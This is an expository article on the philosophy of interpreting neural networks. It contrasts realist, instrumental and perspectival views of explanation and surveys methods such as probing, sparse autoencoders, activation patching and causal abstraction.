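# Instrumental and Perspectival Views of Neural Network Explanation, and Their Relation to Interpretability Methods

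## Neural networks, the methods that explain them, and the question of realism

An explanation of a neural network is an account of how or why it turns inputs into outputs. Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, produce many kinds of explanation, from heat maps laid over photographs to short algorithms that a language model supposedly follows. Philosophers disagree about what these explanations achieve. On the realist view, a good explanation describes structure that the network has regardless of who asks. On the instrumental view, an explanation is a tool, valued for how well it serves prediction, control or another purpose rather than for its literal truth. On the perspectival view, an explanation can be correct, but only relative to a question, a level of description or a standpoint.

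### What a trained network contains

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer receives data as a list of numbers. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function, for example one that turns every negative total into zero. A layer therefore turns a list of numbers *x* into *h* = σ(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* holds the weights, *b* the constants, and σ is the non-linear function. The numbers in *h* are the layer's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The last layer outputs the prediction, such as a label for a photograph or a score for every possible next word.

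Training sets a network's weights. They start at random values, and gradient descent changes them in small steps that reduce the error on a large set of examples. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use as a test case, has 12 layers and more than a hundred million weights, and it carries 768 numbers for each word or word-piece from layer to layer.

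Anyone with a copy of a network can read and change any of these numbers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to being a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Natural scientists usually look for a formalism behind the phenomena they observe, but researchers studying networks already know the formalism and run experiments to understand it. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to interactions among neurons so complex that scientists cannot easily map the neurons' activity onto anything they recognise in the data. They also draw on the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who called a computation opaque when it has too many steps for a person to follow in reasonable time.

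The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for a machine that processes information, and they help state more precisely what is missing. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that suits its task. The algorithmic level concerns which representations it uses and the steps by which it transforms them. The implementation level concerns how physical parts carry out those steps. A complete list of weights settles nearly everything about implementation but leaves the other two levels open. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that an explanation answers a "why" question by compression. For example, someone who has the equation of an idealised pendulum and its starting position can reproduce every later observation from a few symbols. A printout of the weights is as long as the network, so it compresses nothing. They concede that compression alone is not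 enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

Erasmus and colleagues, whose argument Beisbart and Räz review, hold that a network is a causal system and that tracing its causes already explains its outputs. On their account, people lack a second, simpler explanation that makes the first one intelligible. Beisbart and Räz reply that the distinction looks stipulative, because computer scientists do not think they already have an explanation that only needs interpreting. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides accept that the numbers alone do not give people the understanding they want.

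### How the methods work

**Feature attribution** gives each part of an input a score for its effect on one output. For images, the simplest version computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and displays the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. A dermatologist who uses a network to classify photographs of moles can check whether the highlighted pixels lie on the mole or on a ruler next to it. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that saliency was the dominant way of interpreting image classifiers around 2020, though doubts about it were growing. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his own work on the insides of networks from saliency methods.

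A **surrogate model** is a simpler model that stands in for the network. Suppose a network rejects a loan application. An analyst makes many copies of the application with slight changes, such as more income or less debt, records the network's decision on each, and fits a linear formula to the decisions. The coefficients then indicate which factors mattered most for similar applicants, but they may be wrong for applicants who differ more. Beisbart and Räz cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's warning that such after-the-fact explanations are often unreliable and can mislead.

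In **probing**, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a network's internal activations. Linguists and computer scientists probed language models layer by layer and found that the lower layers encode local properties of the text. The method soon had problems with baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that, in poorly designed experiments, probes seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Researchers therefore use a network with random weights as a null model, a comparison system known to lack the mechanism in question.

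**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) address a different obstacle, which is that a single neuron often becomes active for several unrelated things. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) attributes this to the limited number of neurons in a model. An SAE is a second network that rewrites an activation vector *h* as a sum *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …. The vectors *d* are the entries of a large learned dictionary, and nearly all the coefficients *f* are zero for any one input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many entries at once. To interpret an entry, a researcher collects the passages on which its coefficient is highest. If all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher gives the entry that label.

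The word "feature" is ambiguous. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka first define features as interpretable properties that neurons encode, and a few lines later as directions in the network's activation space. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the two senses with a standard philosophical distinction. The *vehicle* of a representation is the internal item that represents something, which may be a neuron or a direction such as *d*₁. The *content* is what the item represents, such as the bridge. Which contents a language model represents is a separate research question from whether their vehicles are single neurons or directions spread over many neurons. An SAE supplies candidate vehicles, to which the person reading the passages assigns content. A label that fits the top fifty passages may still be wrong about the rest.

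Researchers use **ablation and activation patching** to find circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is hypothesised to carry out a given behaviour. In ablation, a researcher replaces a component's output with zero or an average and measures how much the behaviour degrades. In patching, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies a component's activation from one run into the other. Such work led to the discovery of induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue the sequence "ABABA" with "B". Some heads locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token after it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this account covers only part of the path from input to output, because it omits how the model recognises the repetition and how it turns the attended "B" into a prediction.

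**Steering** changes what a network does while it runs. For example, a researcher can average the activations on cheerful texts, subtract the average on gloomy ones, and add the resulting vector to the activations as the model writes. If the method works, the text becomes more cheerful. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the idea to word-vector arithmetic in the 2010s. Success shows that the direction can influence the text's mood, but not that the network itself uses that direction to represent mood.

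Finally, **natural-language explanations** take the form of a phrase or sentence. A language model is given passages on which a neuron or dictionary entry was active and proposes a description, such as "references to baseball". A second model is given only the description and predicts where the unit will be active in new text. Researchers score the description by how well these predictions match the unit's actual activity. They use this procedure to label far more units than people could review themselves. They can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, but its reply is another output that needs explaining.

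### Causal abstraction and the sum of three numbers

Causal abstraction gives an exact meaning to the claim that a network runs a certain algorithm. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that receives three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* and returns their sum. A person might add the first two and then add the third. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, and that its internal state at some location L holds *x* + *y*.

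To test it, the researcher performs an interchange intervention. The network processes the input (1, 2, 3), for which its normal output is 6. Before it finishes, the researcher replaces the state at L with the state that occurred there when the network processed (4, 5, 6). If L holds the sum of the first two numbers, this replaces 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and leaves the third number as 3, so the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

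An answer of 12 would support the hypothesis but would not rule out all the alternatives. The table lists the outputs that other hypotheses about L imply for the same swap and for a second swap, in which the replacement state comes from the input (7, 5, 4).

| What the state at L holds | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after a swap from (7, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 15 |
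| *y* + *z* | 12 | 10 |
| *x* + *z* | 12 | 13 |
| *x* only | 9 | 12 |
| *x* + *y* + *z* | 15 | 16 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Each number in (4, 5, 6) is three more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so all three partial sums lead to the same output. The second swap distinguishes them. Geiger and colleagues therefore require that the network's output match the algorithm's for every pair of inputs. If this holds for all of the algorithm's variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that every intervention on a variable of the algorithm has a matching intervention on a part of the network.

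This requires more than probing does. A probe might recover *z* from the state at L even if nothing later in the network uses that information; the 2021 paper constructs a small network in which a probe finds information with no causal role. Attribution would give L a single importance score without showing what L combines with what. Geiger and colleagues also applied the method to a harder task, in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread"). A model based on BERT, a transformer from 2018, got 88.5% of the test cases right and partly realised the tree-shaped algorithm that had generated the correct answers. An older kind of network scored 46.3% and showed no sign of that structure.

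The match is seldom perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. They also rarely find a variable in a neat group of neurons, so they search for one or more directions in the activations and swap only that part. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tried this on GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers between 1 and 10 without error. Up to layer 4 the network kept the three numbers separate, and by layer 11 only the total remained. In between, the hypothesis that the network adds the first two numbers and then the third was more accurate than those with other partial sums, probably because the model reads from left to right and has no access to the third number while it processes the second. Yet it was only partly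 accurate at these layers. The hypothesis that the state holds the whole sum scored perfectly at every layer because it includes no intermediate step, and swapping everything that matters for the answer also swaps the answer. A hypothesis can therefore easily reach high accuracy if it specifies little about how the network computes the answer. Pîslar and colleagues propose using different algorithms to describe the network on different inputs, and reporting how many inputs the combination explains at each level of accuracy.

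*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023) has since put patching, circuit analysis, SAEs and steering into the same formal language, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats mechanistic interpretability in large models as a search for approximate causal abstractions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the method to a Llama model's reasoning about cyclic concepts, such as months, and concludes that the model relies on ordinary base-10 addition.

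### Realism and its rivals in the philosophy of science

When someone concludes that GPT-2 small adds the first two numbers first, is that a discovery about the network or a convenient way to summarise experiments? Philosophers have long asked the same question about electrons and genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides realism into three commitments: the world scientists investigate exists independently of their minds; scientific claims, including those about things nobody can see, are literally true or false; and the best theories give at least approximate knowledge of that world. Anti-realists reject one or more of these commitments.

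Traditional instrumentalists rejected the literal reading of theories and treated them as devices for predicting observations. On their account, "electron" might mean no more than a white streak in a cloud chamber. That account of meaning proved untenable. Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, from 1980, reads theories literally but holds that scientists should aim for theories that are right about everything observable, and can remain agnostic about the rest. Other anti-realists, in the tradition of Kant, hold that the world as science describes it depends in part on the concepts and training that investigators bring to it. The perspectival view of networks is related to this last position but is milder, since its holders need not doubt that the network exists.

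The best-known argument for realism is that a theory's success is evidence of its truth. Hilary Putnam wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". On this view, theories that were badly wrong about electrons could hardly yield such accurate predictions and fine control. Van Fraassen answered that unsuccessful theories die out as ill-adapted organisms do, so it is unsurprising that the survivors succeed. This explains why scientists now hold successful theories, but arguably not why any particular theory succeeds.

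A second objection concerns base rates. If a medical test detects every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for one healthy person in ten, and one person in a thousand has the disease, only about one positive result in a hundred is correct. Success may likewise be a poor sign of truth if true theories are rare among the candidates, and nobody knows how rare they are. Another reason for caution is that scientists have rejected many theories that were once successful. Realists usually respond by narrowing their claim to mature theories, or to the parts of a theory that were responsible for its successful predictions. Realists about neural networks have a version of Putnam's argument that starts from a network's success on inputs it was not trained on.

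Underdetermination is the other main source of doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces it with the example of someone who spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples just as well as two oranges and six apples. Evidence can likewise fit several rival theories, as the first swap in the sum example left three partial sums possible. More evidence sometimes helps, as the second swap did, but in the harder cases no possible observation would. For example, Newton's mechanics makes the same predictions whether the universe stands still or moves at a constant speed. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin objected that two theories that seem equivalent today may make different testable predictions once instruments and background knowledge improve, so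 anyone claiming permanent equivalence has to establish it case by case.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, who gave the problem its classic form, described another variety of it. A hypothesis can only be tested together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction doesn't show which of them is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed that there was an unknown planet, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they posited did not exist. Interchange interventions have the same difficulty. If no location in a network passes the test for *x* + *y*, the network may not compute that sum, or the researcher may have searched in the wrong layer or for the wrong kind of direction.

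Neural networks change the old debate over realism in one respect. Van Fraassen's distinction between what people can and cannot observe hardly applies to a system whose every number can be inspected. But no one can read directly from those numbers that a certain pattern is a sum or a representation of a bridge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare such features to subatomic particles, which scientists must posit before they can look for them.

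### Three questions

The realist, instrumental and perspectival views give different answers to three questions that discussions of interpretability often run together.

Views differ on whether an explanation describes something in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say it does, because a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour that researchers can extract. An instrumentalist can accept that the swaps come out as predicted without claiming that the network "really" adds the first two numbers. Defenders of the perspectival view agree that an explanation describes something in the network, but say that what it describes shows up only at a chosen level or in answer to a particular question.

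Researchers disagree about whether a network's behaviour has only one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the idealised explanation is unique, while Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that there is a "One True Decomposition". They point out that neuroscientists can describe a neuron's firing as a simple activity at one level and as a mechanism of ion channels at the level below, and that neither description is more correct than the other. They recommend explanatory pluralism, the claim that we need several different explanations of one system. Pluralism does not decide between the three views. An instrumentalist may want different explanations for different purposes, and a realist may hold that the world itself divides in several ways at once, as the philosopher John Dupré does about the kinds that scientists sort things into. Whether experiments on a network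 could ever single out one circuit or algorithm is a separate question, and there are now formal results on it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two standards of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's own activations, layer by layer. For a network that correctly adds three numbers, the explanation "it adds the three numbers" is behaviourally faithful, but it has no intermediate steps to compare with the activations. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), assesses explanations by their virtues, such as simplicity. This approach has a long history in the philosophy of science and an equally old difficulty, since simplicity may make a theory convenient without making it more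 likely to be true. Williams and colleagues propose that researchers judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by a large group of researchers in the field, combines realist and instrumental aims. Its stated aim is to understand the mechanisms underlying networks' capabilities in order to reach concrete scientific and engineering goals.

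An answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others. Williams and colleagues treat mechanisms as real at several levels, deny that any one level is privileged, and hold that the choice of level depends on the researcher's purposes. Their position is close to realism on the first question and to instrumentalism on the third.

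## The realist view that a network contains an algorithm to be found

A realist holds that there is a fact about whether GPT-2 small adds the first two numbers before the third, and that this fact would be the same if nobody had ever experimented on the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this position, which they call the Explanatory View Hypothesis. They contrast it with a "classical" view of machine learning, on which a network is a black box that extrapolates from its training data. On the classical view, the only reason to trust a network is that it has been right before. But if an AI system recommended buying a share, an investor would want to hear about the company's business as well as the system's past record. On the Explanatory View, the network's internal workings contain reasons like those about the company's business, and researchers can extract them.

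### What it means for a network to contain an explanation

The argument starts from generalisation, a network's ability to do well on inputs it was not trained on. Data drawn from the world inherit the world's regularities. A network that generalises must have learned some of these regularities, which then exist as structure inside it. A network trained on random data has no regularities to learn and can only memorise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term *ur-explanation* for the ideal account of a network's behaviour on a given range of inputs, stated in terms of the structure it has learned. They allow that this account may be inelegant, because a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb, in which case the ur-explanation describes those.

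An ur-explanation consists of computations over representations, so it depends on what counts as a representation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. In the example of the three numbers, the state at location L represents *x* + *y* only if it passes all three. The information test requires that a probe can read the sum from the state. The use test requires that erasing this information makes the network's answers worse. The misrepresentation test requires that copying in the state from another input makes the network continue as if *x* + *y* had the value it has for that other input. This last test reflects the idea that something can represent only if it can also represent wrongly.

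Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define explanatory faithfulness formally. For each input in a range D, an explanation E implies what the network's activations at layer *i* should be, written *s*ᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful over D to the extent that *s*ᵢ closely matches the real activations, *x*ᵢ, at every layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that Neel Nanda and colleagues met this standard in 2023 with their explanation of a small network that does modular arithmetic. Other published explanations match less closely at each layer, and the network's performance changes noticeably when researchers substitute the explanation for part of the real computation.

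A printout of every activation satisfies the definition, because it matches the network at every layer, but it helps nobody understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such printouts straightforward explanations and reject them because they are neither concise nor illuminating. That is reasonable, but it adds a second standard to faithfulness. Any explanation shorter than the printout must omit something, and the definition does not settle what it may omit.

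### Four conditions on a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Each condition excludes something that people offer as an explanation of AI.

A model-level explanation concerns the network alone. A language model outputs only a probability for each possible next word-piece, and a chatbot adds software for tasks such as choosing among them and calling other programs. Explaining a chatbot's answer by reading the reasoning it wrote out beforehand explains the whole system, so it is not model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the field settled on networks through historical accident. They also concede that systems, rather than networks, act in the world, and that an account of the network may not be enough to predict what a system will do.

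An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" describes a chain of causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether. The definition also excludes idealisations and rules of thumb that have no counterpart in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that people who reject scientific realism may be unable to give ontic explanations, because they may not believe in the entities concerned. Oddly, this implies that two researchers could run the same patching experiments and draw the same circuit, but only the one who believed in the circuit would be doing mechanistic interpretability.

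A causal-mechanistic explanation describes every step from cause to effect. Correlation alone does not meet this condition. Reports of shark attacks help predict ice cream sales because both rise in hot weather, but the attacks do not cause the sales. A probe's success on its own is correlational evidence. The condition also rules out explanations by general law or by purpose. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law without describing how the atoms vibrate harder and move apart. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives a purpose without describing valves or muscle.

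Falsifiability, in Karl Popper's sense, requires that some possible result count against the explanation. The hypothesis that L holds *x* + *y* meets this requirement because any output other than 12 in the first swap would count against it. Labeling a dictionary entry "active in various contexts" does not meet it, because the label is compatible with any result.

### Studying networks as biologists study organisms

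Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw on the life sciences to propose a similar programme. In their view, most research in explainable AI follows a divide-and-conquer strategy: researchers develop many methods, identify a situation in which someone needs an explanation, and match a method to it. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn which changes to the application would have reversed the decision. Kästner and Crook accept that such methods serve their purposes, but they object that the separate results do not together explain how the trained network works as a whole, which people need to understand to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

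Kästner and Crook propose investigating complex networks as if they were organisms. A network's programmers choose the number of layers and the training procedure, but not the organisation that emerges from training. To find that organisation, researchers would look for patterns, divide the network's function into smaller ones, locate the parts that seem to perform each, and intervene on those parts to test whether they do. The parts may be single neurons, circuits or patterns spread over many neurons. They admit that this takes much more time and work than applying a ready-made method.

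Kästner and Crook use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet, to show why the effort can be worthwhile. CLIP may classify an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck to it. Ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this weakness. A heat map that highlights the label shows what misled CLIP, but not why CLIP relied on the label over the fruit. Gabriel Goh and colleagues examined CLIP's internals and found neurons that respond both to pictures and to text. Knowing this, people can explain the mistake and predict others like it. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport weapons scanner had the same vulnerability.

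The CLIP case is a good argument for looking inside networks but a weaker one for realism. The benefits Kästner and Crook stress are prediction, control and safety, which an instrumentalist also wants. They also treat opacity as relative to a person's interests and knowledge, so the same network can be more opaque to a regulator than to its developer. Their position is realist because they speak of *uncovering* an organisation that training produced before anyone looked for it.

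### The no-miracles argument, applied twice

Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise that the ontic condition is hard to check, because there is no obvious test for whether a feature is real. They rely instead on Putnam's argument that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong. They apply it first to the network, which they treat like a scientific theory, and then to the researcher's explanation of the network.

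1. Trained networks make accurate predictions about new data, in tasks that range from classifying images to playing Go and writing code.
2. This success would be miraculous if the networks' representations and computations did not correspond, at least approximately, to entities and laws behind the data.
3. A straightforward explanation of success is preferable to a miraculous one.
4. Successful networks therefore represent real things, and there is an ur-explanation to find.
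5. Some researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer very well, and the activations pass Harding's tests when researchers intervene on them.
6. It would be a remarkable coincidence if explanations as successful as this were routinely different from the ur-explanation.
7. The researcher's explanation is therefore likely to be approximately faithful to the ur-explanation.

They conclude that people should be realists about features, meaning variables in the network's computation, and that the ur-explanation is unique.

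An instrumentalist can accept premises 1 and 5, which report successes, and reject premises 2 and 6, which infer truth from success. Van Fraassen's comparison with natural selection suits networks well, because gradient descent moves the weights away from settings that predict badly. But gradient descent selects for success on the training data, and premise 1 concerns new data, so the instrumentalist has to add that the new data usually resemble the old. If the dermatologist's network classifies moles by the ruler next to them, it will do well on new photographs from the same clinic without representing anything about disease. A realist can reply that the network does represent something real, the ruler. But then success shows only that the network uses some regularity in its data, which is much less than premise 2 suggests.

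Premise 6 raises a different problem. An explanation that predicts activations well satisfies an instrumentalist, and claiming that it *is* the network's own algorithm adds no new prediction. A realist could also require it to predict the effects of interventions that nobody considered when devising it, since success there is harder to attribute to fitting. But even an approximately true explanation might not be the only one, because two different explanations might both predict the activations well. A later section covers results about circuits and algorithms that bear on whether this happens in practice.

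The base-rate objection applies here too, since a good test result is weak evidence of faithfulness if few proposed explanations are faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer to Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann's probabilistic version of the argument, which avoids the base-rate fallacy. They also suggest testing circuit explanations with statistical hypothesis tests, but warn that results at the significance levels now in use may be much too weak as evidence of faithfulness.

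### Convergence between networks

If networks track the real structure of the world, separately trained networks should come to resemble each other. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow larger and predict better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the no-miracles argument could explain this convergence, since the networks would all be approaching the true structure of the process that generated their data. Chris Olah and colleagues had already found edge and curve detectors in several image classifiers with different designs in 2020, though they said more work was needed to learn whether such cases were typical.

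Agreement between networks is good evidence that they have found real divisions in nature only if they reached it independently. But networks learn by gradient descent from photographs and texts that people made, with human instruments, of things people thought worth recording. These shared influences could produce agreement whether or not the networks have found such divisions. Edge detectors are especially weak evidence, because detecting edges is close to the best way to encode a small patch of any photograph. Finding them in many networks is little evidence that the networks also share a concept of a dog. Researchers are also more likely to notice features they recognise than features like a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

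Defenders of convergence can reply that any one source will have less influence as training data become more varied. This is plausible up to a point, but satellite images and medical scans also come from instruments that people designed for their own purposes. Convergence would strongly support realism only if networks trained on very different data sets were still very similar.

Researchers often measure the similarity of two networks by giving them the same inputs and checking whether inputs that lie close together in one network's activations also lie close together in the other's. Two networks could agree on all these distances and still use different directions in activation space, or reach their outputs by different steps. Convergence on such a measure would therefore not show that they run the same algorithm.

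These criticisms weaken premise 2, which connects a network's structure to the world, but not the more modest claim that each network has a structure of its own. A network that had learned only the habits of human photographers would still have learned them in some definite way.

### The strong feature hypothesis

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often rely on a more specific kind of realism. Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs as a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examined it in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent properties as directions in their activations. This hypothesis dates to 2013 work on word vectors, and researchers still build on it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls it "remarkably useful".

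Smith distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, that some or many of the properties a network uses have their own directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all of them do. He thought the evidence for the weak form was considerable but gave little support to the strong form, because a method that looks for directions can succeed many times without showing that a network contains nothing else. SAEs can be useful even if the strong form is false. Their guiding assumption, according to *Methodological disaster zone*, is that networks store "at least some" of their features as directions.

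A second assumption, monosemanticity, is that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. If this and the strong form were both true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe a network completely. Some researchers have proposed making AI safe by listing every feature and checking whether any is dangerous.

Smith gives several reasons to doubt monosemanticity. First, we don't have a clear way to tell which concepts are simple. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of all the breeds. Second, some variables have no meaning outside the program that uses them. For example, a program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so a researcher who looks only at the passages on which it is active would struggle to interpret it. Finally, a larger dictionary can describe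 the network less well. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six directions. A large SAE might instead learn nine entries, one for each combination such as "red circle", which would hide that the network combines colours with shapes. Researchers have since begun to study the instability of such dictionaries.

His most important objection concerns the strong form. Smith takes from Daniel Dennett a distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it encodes that thing, as a spreadsheet cell encodes a price, and tacitly if it behaves in the right way without any such part. In Smith's example, a network that plays chess might look up a stored rule about how knights move and then apply it. But applying a rule is also a skill, and if every skill required another stored rule, the process would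 never end. At some point the network must act correctly without looking up a rule, perhaps through a collection of circuits none of which encodes the rule.

Dennett had illustrated the same point with a real conversation. The designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained many explicit representations, but no line of its code contained anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from the operation of the whole program, so someone who catalogued every explicit representation would have missed it.

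In a discussion below the post, readers asked what evidence could refute the strong form. Smith answered that a structure would count against it if it had a clear role in the computation but could not be described in terms of separate directions. He cited a paper on representations that need more than one dimension. The day of the week, for example, is cyclic and fits naturally on a circle, which a single direction cannot represent. Smith also said that one could always save the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely.

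Smith later reviewed his own post and thought he had been too cautious, writing that a better title would have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now considered the regress fatal to any version that includes monosemanticity, because if a network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something still has to explain how the feature understands the concept. He found it more defensible, though still doubtful, to say that directions are the network's main internal format and leave open what they mean. He thought the field had by then largely moved away from "SAE realism", and that people still valued SAEs for exploration and debugging, but more as an approximation than as a way to find the network's true variables. He also conceded that he had stated the weak form more strongly than the evidence supported, since the evidence mainly showed that researchers can often find *some* things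 represented as directions.

The regress argument is a strong objection to the idea that features alone explain what a network does. It is less clear that it rules out the catalogue of features as one part of an explanation. A direction for Arabic text does not have to understand Arabic if later parts of the network use it to choose Arabic words, and a researcher can describe how they do so. The argument shows that some of a network's competence must be tacit, but not how much.

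### How a realist can reply

A realist does not have to defend the strong feature hypothesis. Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute the linear picture to SAEs and say they are not committed to any particular way of representing features. If a network stores a quantity on a circle, or spreads a skill over many circuits, the ur-explanation will describe the circle or the circuits. Tacit knowledge still has a mechanism too. In the chess program, for example, every queen move followed from the code, and a patient enough reader could have worked out why those rules tended to bring the queen out early.

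This reply preserves realism, but it means that "It wants its queen out early" is not an explanatorily faithful account, however well it predicts the program's play, because it matches no intermediate state of the program. A realist can say that it is only a rule of thumb, or that it describes a real pattern at a higher level, which was closer to Dennett's own view. Smith gives another example that tests the model-level condition. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, chooses many of its moves by searching through possible continuations, and the reason it chooses one move over another may exist only in the search as a whole. That search runs in ordinary software around the network, so an explanation of the network alone would leave it out.

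Realism also does not guarantee that people could understand the algorithm once they found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider that a network might depend on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand everything important in such a network's behaviour, or most of it in a weaker version. They offer no argument for the principle and leave others to prove or refute it, but they think mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if even the weaker version is false.

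They also make concessions to the other two views. They write that the best explanation depends on the concepts a person already has and on what the person wants to use the explanation for. Someone who needs a guarantee that a system is safe requires more precision than someone who wants to steer its tone. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and they add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. This choice affects their own definition of faithfulness, which requires that an explanation's activations "closely match" the network's. Two researchers who measure closeness differently may disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful, even if both believe there is a single ur-explanation.

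## The instrumental view that explanations are tools

For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, a person's purposes determine how precise an explanation of a network must be. On the instrumental view, purposes also determine whether the explanation is good at all, and its literal truth matters only where the purpose requires it. Philosophers have arrived at this view from three doctrines that people often confuse: one about what scientific claims mean, one about what scientists should believe, and one about what makes an inquiry succeed.

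### Meaning, belief and success

Classical instrumentalism is a doctrine about meaning, under which "GPT-2 small adds the first two numbers before the third" would be shorthand for a list of outputs after particular swaps. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a similar view of explanation, in which the entities need not exist and only help people organise experimental results. Some readers find the same idea in Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as if it had beliefs. But researchers also use such claims to design new experiments. If the state at L holds *x* + *y*, for example, then erasing it should ruin the model's sums but not its ability to repeat the third number, and a list of predictions about swaps does not imply that result.

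Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism avoids this problem because it concerns belief. A scientist who accepts the claim about GPT-2 small takes it literally and uses it to plan experiments, but believes only that it fits everything observable.

For pragmatists, whether an explanation is good depends on what people are trying to do. John Dewey, who called his philosophy instrumentalism, thought of ideas as plans of action that people test by seeing whether the plans solve the problem that prompted the inquiry. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls his version of pragmatism a kind of realism, in which a thing is real to the extent that people can rely on it in activities that fit together and achieve their aims. By this standard, the SAE direction labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" would become more real as researchers found more things they could reliably do with it.

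Angela Potochnik is a pragmatist about explanation in particular. In her account, an explanation is an act of communication that gives an audience information about a causal pattern, which is a regularity in how changes to one thing produce changes in another. A complex system contains many such patterns, and the audience's interests determine which of them an explanation should convey. But the patterns themselves are part of the system, so a pragmatist of this kind can be a realist about them. Similarly, some AI laboratories now choose interpretability projects for their practical benefits, and doing so doesn't commit them to a view about truth.

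### What counts as observable in a network

Van Fraassen counts something as observable if a person could perceive it unaided in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons are observable because an astronaut could see them from nearby. An electron is unobservable, although its track in a cloud chamber is observable. If we apply this distinction literally to a computer, the charges in a memory chip are unobservable and the numbers on a screen are observable. This doesn't help much with activations, because an activation is a number in a calculation that could run on many kinds of chip. Being agnostic about the charges is no reason to be agnostic about the number.

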